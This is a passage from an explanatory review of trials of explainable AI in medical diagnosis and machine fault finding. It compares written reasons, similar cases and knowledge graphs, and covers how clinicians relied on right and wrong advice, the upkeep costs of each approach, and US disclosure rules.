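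The AI's advice was always correct, although the clinicians didn't know this. Clinicians who agreed with it were therefore always right, so the study can't show whether examples improved their judgement or just made them more likely to agree with the AI. The extra tests also look wasteful because the AI was never wrong. If it had missed some infections, a clinician who distrusted it enough to order a test would have caught them.

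### Similar images and written reasons for skin disease

A larger study did include wrong advice. *Nature Medicine* published it on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI. The detailed figures below come from a preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

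In one experiment, 623 members of the public looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 and wrong about 2. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an older language model that can interpret images. The AI changed people's accuracy by these numbers of percentage points:

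| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Displays that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. Written explanations had the largest effect in both cases, and they did significantly more harm than the plain prediction when the AI was wrong. They still raised overall accuracy the most because the AI was usually right. Assuming the effects stayed the same, people would be less accurate with written explanations than with the plain prediction only if the AI was wrong about more than roughly 42% of photographs.

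The content of these explanations resembles expert knowledge, but the system does not select it as an expert would. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. The language model then justified the wrong answer with criteria that doctors use, such as the two halves of the mole not matching.

The similar images had a comparable weakness, because they always showed the condition the AI had predicted and never a nearest unlike neighbour. Xu, Hu and colleagues suggest that similar images may suit the public better than written explanations because people have to make the comparison themselves. When the AI was wrong, the images did less harm than the written explanations but slightly more than the plain prediction. Adding an image of the other condition might help, but this experiment didn't test that.

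People also found it hard to tell good written explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for accuracy and usefulness. When the AI was right, people still relied on poor written explanations more than on poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026) that vague or generic explanations were especially convincing to non-experts.

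### Whether physicians resisted the wrong advice

Another experiment in the same study gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They saw photographs of skin conditions and named up to three possible diagnoses for each. On their own, they put the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. The AI raised this by more than 20 percentage points.

The physicians gained most from the plain prediction, at 25.8 points, and least from the written explanation, at 17.7. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with no explanation, but the difference was not significant, so it is weak evidence for leaving explanations out.

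When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any of the displays. Xu, Hu and colleagues conclude that physicians used their own expertise to resist the mistakes. That may be true, but these physicians were right only about one time in nine, so wrong advice could reduce their accuracy by only about 11 percentage points. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would not have lost any accuracy.

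Medical students who did the same task seemed to defer to the AI more than the physicians did. This supports the idea that experience helps, but the measure of deference has the same problem. It counted people as deferential if they were wrong in every case where the AI was wrong. This included people who ignored the AI and made their own mistakes, which must have been common in such a difficult task.

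Written explanations did have one benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did without AI, even when the AI was wrong. This would help a doctor decide when to ask for a second opinion.

Showing the AI's answer first may undo some of that benefit. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis. The order made no difference to final accuracy. Columbia DBMI reports that clinicians' ability to catch the AI's errors depended on thinking for themselves first. A system could therefore ask the invented patient's doctor for a diagnosis before it displays "syncope" and the reasons for it.

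However, other evidence favours giving advice early. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnoses when doctors received them before forming a view, but had little effect afterwards. Early advice may introduce possibilities that doctors would otherwise miss, but it may also make them less likely to question the advice.

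### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues ran their own trial with 101 US radiologists, doctors who specialise in interpreting scans. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 real patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, also an older model, in one of three formats:

| Format | Cases GPT-4 got right, out of 20 | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed the advice when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
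|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 15 | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons | 13 with the first diagnosis, 16 with any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 16 | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The step-by-step format produced the only significant gain over no AI and beat the short answer by 7.2 points. This is the strongest recent result in favour of written reasons, but it is only indirect evidence about a knowledge graph. A language model wrote the reasons, no expert approved them, and nobody saw similar past cases.

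Some of the gain may have come from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, so the group shown step-by-step reasons received a correct diagnosis for one more patient out of 20 than the group shown short answers. That difference could account for up to 5 percentage points of the gain. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at patients for whom the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step reasons had no significant effect, but this check left out the patients for whom the format might have mattered most. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, still favoured the step-by-step format.

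The radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time whether it came with step-by-step reasons or as a short answer, which doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' view that the reasons helped radiologists recognise mistakes. When the diagnosis was correct, they followed it slightly more often if the step-by-step explanation contained errors (94.0%) than if it didn't (90.8%). If they had been judging the AI by its reasoning, faulty reasons should have made them more suspicious.

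The reasons may instead have helped radiologists accept correct advice. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong, 94.0% followed the step-by-step version and 81.2% followed the short one. When the explanation was also correct, the two rates were almost equal. Accepting more right answers without accepting more wrong ones is an improvement, but the mistakes in the explanations make it hard to say why radiologists did so.

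The ranked list did worst when the advice was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities feels complete, so doctors stop looking for others. For example, a list headed by syncope, with epilepsy and psychogenic seizures underneath, could leave a doctor less inclined to check for a dangerous heart rhythm. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, two-sided explanations seemed to reduce acceptance of wrong answers, so it may matter whether a display includes reasons against its first choice.

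Specialists may gain more from explanations in their own terms. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) compares 76 dermatologists' performance with an AI's predictions alone and with explanations added. Their average accuracy in diagnosing melanomas and harmless moles rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a small but significant gain. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. This is encouraging for knowledge-driven explanations, but the averages don't show whether the dermatologists rejected more wrong advice or accepted more correct advice.

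### Liking, persuasion, understanding and appropriate reliance

The studies seem to disagree partly because they measure different things:

| What researchers want to know | What they measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Do people like the explanation? | Ratings of trust or how convincing it is | Whether the advice deserved that trust |
| Does it persuade them? | How often they follow the advice | Whether they follow right and wrong advice equally |
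| Do they understand the system? | Whether they can name the deciding factor or predict the next answer | Whether they can tell when the system is wrong |
| Do they rely on it appropriately? | How often they accept right advice and reject wrong advice, counted separately | Why they accepted or rejected it |

An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. In the insulin experiments, rules helped people name the deciding factor but didn't significantly improve their decisions. In the skin study, the written explanations were the most persuasive, which helped the public when the AI was right and harmed them when it was wrong. In the strep throat study, clinicians followed the AI's advice even though they trusted the AI less than the Centor Score.

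For the invented patient, a doctor might like the causal path, understand that the quick recovery mattered, and accept "syncope". None of this shows that the doctor would have rejected "syncope" if the patient had had a seizure. Researchers can find that out only by giving doctors wrong advice and recording whether they accept it.

Detecting a difference in how often doctors reject wrong advice takes many judgements. Suppose doctors reject 50% of wrong advice with one kind of explanation and 60% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 385 judgements of wrong advice for each kind. If each doctor saw two wrong answers, as members of the public did in the skin study, this would take nearly 200 doctors for each kind, and probably more, because two judgements by the same doctor tend to be alike. The skin study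 had about 38 physicians for each display, and the radiology trial had about 25 radiologists in each group, so either could easily have missed a difference of this size.

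## Gaps and errors in the knowledge or the records

A careful doctor can still reach the wrong diagnosis if the guideline behind an explanation is out of date, or if the past patients it cites had the wrong diagnoses. The links and cases usually look normal either way, so the doctor needs other details to notice the problem:

| Fault | What the invented patient's doctor would see | What could reveal it |
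|---|---|---|
| The graph is out of date | The same path as before the guideline changed | The date of each source |
| The graph lacks a link | A path that looks complete | A list of findings the software didn't use |
| The graph states a disputed link as fact | An ordinary link | Sources that disagree, side by side |
| Past patients have wrong diagnoses | An ordinary count, such as 7 of 10 | How and when someone confirmed each diagnosis |
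| The case base leaves out a group | The closest patients from other groups | The ages and other details of those patients |
| The case base repeats past habits of care | A consistent pattern | Which tests each patient had, and what happened to them later |

Missing links are hard to spot because a path displays only the findings it uses.

Doctors often misdiagnose blackouts, so some of the recorded diagnoses are likely to be wrong. Suppose all ten of the invented patient's nearest neighbours had fainted, but doctors mistook the jerking for epilepsy in three of them. The display would show seven cases of syncope and three of epilepsy, which would make epilepsy look more likely than it is. Adding more records wouldn't help if doctors kept making the same mistake.

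Doctors' past habits can also be mistaken for evidence. If a hospital's doctors rarely order an electrocardiogram for young people who collapse, its case base will contain few young patients with diagnosed heart rhythm problems. The next doctor will see ten similar patients with no recorded rhythm problem and may skip the test too.

A case-based system can add to its own errors. If a doctor accepts the system's diagnosis of syncope for a patient who had a seizure, and the system stores the case, that mistake becomes a precedent for the next similar patient. The system could wait for months of follow-up before storing a case, but its case base would then grow more slowly.

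A wrong link in the expert knowledge affects every patient whose path includes it until an expert corrects it, which takes only one correction. Someone has to find and correct each wrong case in the records separately, although each one affects only similar patients.

### A rare disease

Pseudohypoparathyroidism is a group of rare disorders in which the body resists parathyroid hormone, which helps control calcium levels. Low calcium can cause seizures, or muscle spasms that look like them, so doctors sometimes diagnose epilepsy instead.

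A hospital's case base might contain only three such patients. Even if all three were among a new patient's ten nearest neighbours, a majority vote would give epilepsy as the diagnosis if the other seven had it. Three in ten is still a good reason to test the patient's calcium, but a program that displayed only the winning diagnosis and its supporting cases would hide those three.

Experts can describe a disease without waiting for more patients. For *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for Clinical Decision Support*, Saidu and Wall (2026) used textbooks, guidelines and research papers to build a graph of 160 concepts and 252 links by hand. It covers pseudohypoparathyroidism and some of epilepsy. When a clinician types a question, the software retrieves links from the graph and instructs a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to answer only from them.

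Ten medical professionals, all early in their careers, diagnosed three simulated patients without this tool and then the same three with the tool available. The text and the results table disagree about how many recognised the disease with the tool's help:

| Patient | Recognised the disease without the tool | Recognised it with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Woman of 34 with a typical form of pseudohypoparathyroidism | 1 of 10 | 7 (text) or 9 (table) |
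| Girl of 9 with an atypical form | 0 of 10 | 6 (text) or 8 (table) |
| Woman of 55 with severe malaria, which the graph didn't cover | 4 of 10 | The tool had no relevant information |

Even the lower figures are a large improvement, but the experiment made it easy for the tool to help. The graph covered only two diseases, so a clinician who asked about puzzling findings was unlikely to find a wrong answer. A graph of thousands of diseases would contain many more wrong answers. The clinicians had also already spent time on each patient. Saidu and Wall accept that they therefore cannot credit the tool with the faster diagnoses they measured, although their abstract does so.

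The tool often reported that its knowledge base lacked the relevant information. It did so in 3 of the 20 attempts at the first two patients, when it had nothing useful to offer, and for the three clinicians who consulted it about malaria. Saidu and Wall think that reporting these gaps increased clinicians' trust.

However, an answer given without this message may not have come from the graph. In a separate test of ten questions, the model correctly named the genetic mutation behind the disease, although none of the links it retrieved supported the answer. In another answer, it included a subtype that didn't belong. A clinician who sees the message can't tell whether the graph lacks the fact or the question was badly worded. Some participants failed to get useful answers that were in the graph.

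For the malaria patient, seven of the ten clinicians were confident enough not to use the tool, but only four had diagnosed malaria, so at least three were confident without having recognised the disease. Saidu and Wall also report that two clinicians felt slightly more confident after the tool gave them no help, though their table shows only one. A gap in the graph is not evidence that a diagnosis is right, so it is no reason for more confidence.

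The graph also had faults that its users couldn't see. It recorded whether symptoms were present, but not their severity, frequency or triggers, and it left out newer and less established findings. Saidu and Wall add that it reflected its creator's priorities, and might emphasise low calcium as the cause of a seizure while overlooking a neurological cause. The selection of links could mislead users even if every link had a respectable source.

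### A new disease

If a newly approved drug causes fainting, patients will probably collapse before anyone knows why, so a case base can be updated before the expert knowledge can. Once a doctor has confirmed one case, the program can show it to the next doctor with a similar patient.

But the case base needs a field for the drug. Without one, the program can't compare patients by drug, and will match these patients with people who fainted for ordinary reasons. The earliest records will also contain the wrong explanation until someone corrects them. If the program takes a vote of the ten most similar cases, a single correct record won't change its answer.

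Experts usually don't add a link from the drug to fainting until they are willing to state that the drug causes it. Until then, the doctor would see the graph's usual path from standing to fainting, with no sign that anything was missing. Once added, that single link applies to everyone who takes the drug, including people unlike the first patients. If the experts are wrong, the error applies just as widely.

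Experts who know that a drug lowers blood pressure can sometimes add a warning about fainting before the first case occurs.

### A patient unlike those in the records

A university clinic's case base might contain only people under 30. If an 80-year-old visitor stands for a long time, turns pale, collapses, jerks briefly and recovers quickly, the episode resembles that of the invented 24-year-old, but a dangerous heart rhythm is a more likely cause at 80.

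The similarity score may not reveal the problem. Suppose the four findings keep their original weights, which add up to 8, and age has a weight of 1 and the same 80-year limit as before. Compared with a 24-year-old who has the same four findings, the visitor scores 1 − 56/80 = 0.3 for age. The overall similarity is (8 + 0.3) ÷ 9 = 0.92, so a warning set to appear below 0.8 wouldn't appear.

If the display includes the past patients' ages, the doctor can see that all ten are at least 50 years younger than the current patient and ignore the count. Reweighting the cases for local disease rates could not correct the count, because the case base has no older patients.

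The causal path would give the doctor less warning. Blood pools in the legs of an 80-year-old too, and the path doesn't show which patients the experts had in mind. Medical knowledge also comes from studies of particular groups, as the figure of 20 jerks did, but a link stated as a general fact doesn't show which group was studied. But experts can write links about older people and the tablets they often take even if the clinic has never treated an older patient. If somebody added those links, the graph might help this patient when the case base can't.

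### Faults in machines

Before faults happen, engineers routinely use failure mode and effects analysis to list how each component could fail, what might cause the failure and what effects it would have. A graph built from this analysis can cover a fault that no service record contains.

Records of actual failures are often scarce. Klein, Malburg and Bergmann (2025), in *Combining informed data-driven anomaly detection with knowledge graphs for root cause analysis*, point out that factories usually have only a few labelled examples. Their system therefore learns what normal operation looks like and uses a graph to diagnose anything unusual:

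1. A neural network compares four seconds of data with examples of normal operation, and flags the data if even the closest example is too different.
2. The program replaces one stream of data at a time, such as the readings from a vibration sensor, with the same stream from the closest normal example. If the data then look more normal, that stream is a suspect.
3. The program searches the graph for faults linked to the suspect streams. It can exclude a fault if the component wasn't running or the expected symptoms are absent.

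The second step resembles a comparison with a nearest unlike neighbour, and the third cites expert knowledge, so an engineer could see both what was unusual and what might explain it.

Klein and colleagues tested the system on a small-scale model factory with five workstations, 61 data streams and 28 labels for faults they caused deliberately. With a complete graph, the best version identified the fault or the affected component for about 60% of the anomalies it detected. It suggested 4.1 faults, or 2.3 components, for each correct one. Some of the errors arose before the program used the graph. It ranked a relevant data stream first for only 25% of the anomalies, and even a correct link in the graph is of little use when the search starts from the wrong sensor.

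They then deleted links to imitate the incomplete graphs common in practice, so an exact search could no longer find every fault. Two other methods represent the graph's contents as lists of numbers, which can be used to estimate which links are missing. These methods needed fewer suggestions than an exact search backed up by random guessing, in some cases about half as many. One was a form of case-based reasoning, but its "cases" were fault descriptions built from the graph, so the result doesn't show how well real service records would fill the gaps.

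If an exact search finds nothing, the engineer knows to look elsewhere. But a guessed link may mislead the engineer by looking just like one that an expert wrote, so the display should label it as a guess.

Another approach collects expert knowledge during repairs. In *Advancing Fault Diagnosis through Ontology-Based Knowledge Capture and Application* (2024), Fernández del Amo, Erkoyuncu and colleagues studied a loading arm and a helicopter mission system. They were concerned with investigations that end in "no fault found", often because the diagnostic system doesn't include the relevant fault.

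DIAGONT, an ontology developed by Fernández del Amo and colleagues, provides forms on which experts record what they observed and how they reasoned. An expert might recognise a failing gearbox from its "cranky" sound or corroded surface. If someone expresses those signs as measurements, a microphone or camera can detect them. A monitoring program uses the experts' reports and new sensor data to create rules. Its developers report that diagnosis was more accurate and efficient than with traditional methods, and that noticeably fewer investigations found no fault.

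Each report is both a past case and a source of expert knowledge, so an engineer who doubts a rule could look up the repair behind it. For the same reason, a mistake in a report can end up in a rule. Suppose a technician replaces a pump, but the machine restarts only because they also pushed a loose cable back into place. The technician would report the pump as the fault, which might lead later technicians to replace working pumps.

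### What upkeep costs

The main drawback of a graph is the time experts must spend on it. Saidu and Wall needed 252 links to cover one rare disease and a few facts about epilepsy. The graph that Klein and colleagues used for their model factory contains nearly 5,600 logical statements. If an expert took ten minutes to check each link, Saidu and Wall's graph would take 42 hours. The 15 million relations in the Unified Medical Language System would take 2.5 million hours, and some of the relations would be out of date before the experts finished.

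A language model can save time on large graphs by drafting the links, as one did for KPI, but an expert still has to check the important ones. Recording the source of each link also saves time, because when a guideline changes, software can find every link that cites the old version.

Hospitals create patient records anyway, but turning them into reliable cases takes work. If two experts each spent 15 minutes confirming each diagnosis, 1,000 cases would take 500 hours of expert time. Some diagnoses need months of follow-up to confirm. Written records need little storage, but scans and long recordings from machines need much more.

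Privacy is a bigger difference between the two approaches. A graph built from textbooks contains no patient records. A case base that shows one patient's history to another patient's doctor needs a legal basis, limits on access and the removal of identifying details. Removing names may not be enough, since a town might have only one 34-year-old woman with pseudohypoparathyroidism. Removing her age and medication too would protect her better, but a doctor needs those details to judge the comparison.

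### What users should be told

In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for electronic health record software. The programme is voluntary, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to avoid cuts to some Medicare payments.

An ONC rule finalised in December 2023 divides decision support into two types. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) quotes the definition of a predictive tool, which uses models that "derive relationships from training data" to produce a prediction, recommendation or similar output. Evidence-based tools are the non-predictive ones that clinicians see during their work, according to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The rule gave developers until the end of 2024 to make details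 called source attributes available in plain language. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) includes these:

| Type of tool | Examples of details to disclose |
|---|---|
| Evidence-based | Citation, developer, source of funding, release and revision dates, and use of certain data about patients' demographics, social circumstances and health |
| Predictive | Output, intended use, uses outside its scope, and descriptions of the data for training and testing |

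A program that applies rules written by experts, as MYCIN did, would probably count as evidence-based. A language model that uses a graph of expert knowledge would probably count as predictive, because the model learned from training data. Its users would need details about both the graph and the model, since the graph could be out of date and the model's output could fail to reflect it.

ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to ask developers to "show me the source attributes!" Less than two years later, ONC decided to drop the requirement for both types of tool. It published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October. The old requirements formally stand until the change takes effect on 28 December.

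National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that the new rule also ends the requirements for managing the risks of predictive tools, but keeps a requirement about feedback on evidence-based tools. ONC's reasons include developers' reports that most clinicians didn't engage with the disclosures. Hospitals and clinicians objected that they would now have to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

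Clinicians' low use of the details is a weak reason to stop requiring them. A doctor with a patient waiting is unlikely to read about training data, but the person who buys or audits the hospital's software might. Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts.

To avoid regulation as a medical device, software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA lists its January 2026 guidance on this condition as final. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends disclosing the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. National Law Review notes that the software should also show relevant details about the patient and what remains unknown. The FDA also considers how urgent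 the decision is, since a clinician with seconds to act can't review much.

A description of the patient population would show a doctor assessing the 80-year-old visitor that the case base contained only young people. A list of unknowns for the invented 24-year-old would include the uncounted jerks and the missing electrocardiogram. But even with all this information, a doctor could still not know that three of the ten past patients had the wrong diagnosis, or that a new guideline had replaced a linked one. To catch those errors, the doctor would need to see how each diagnosis was confirmed and when an expert last checked each link.
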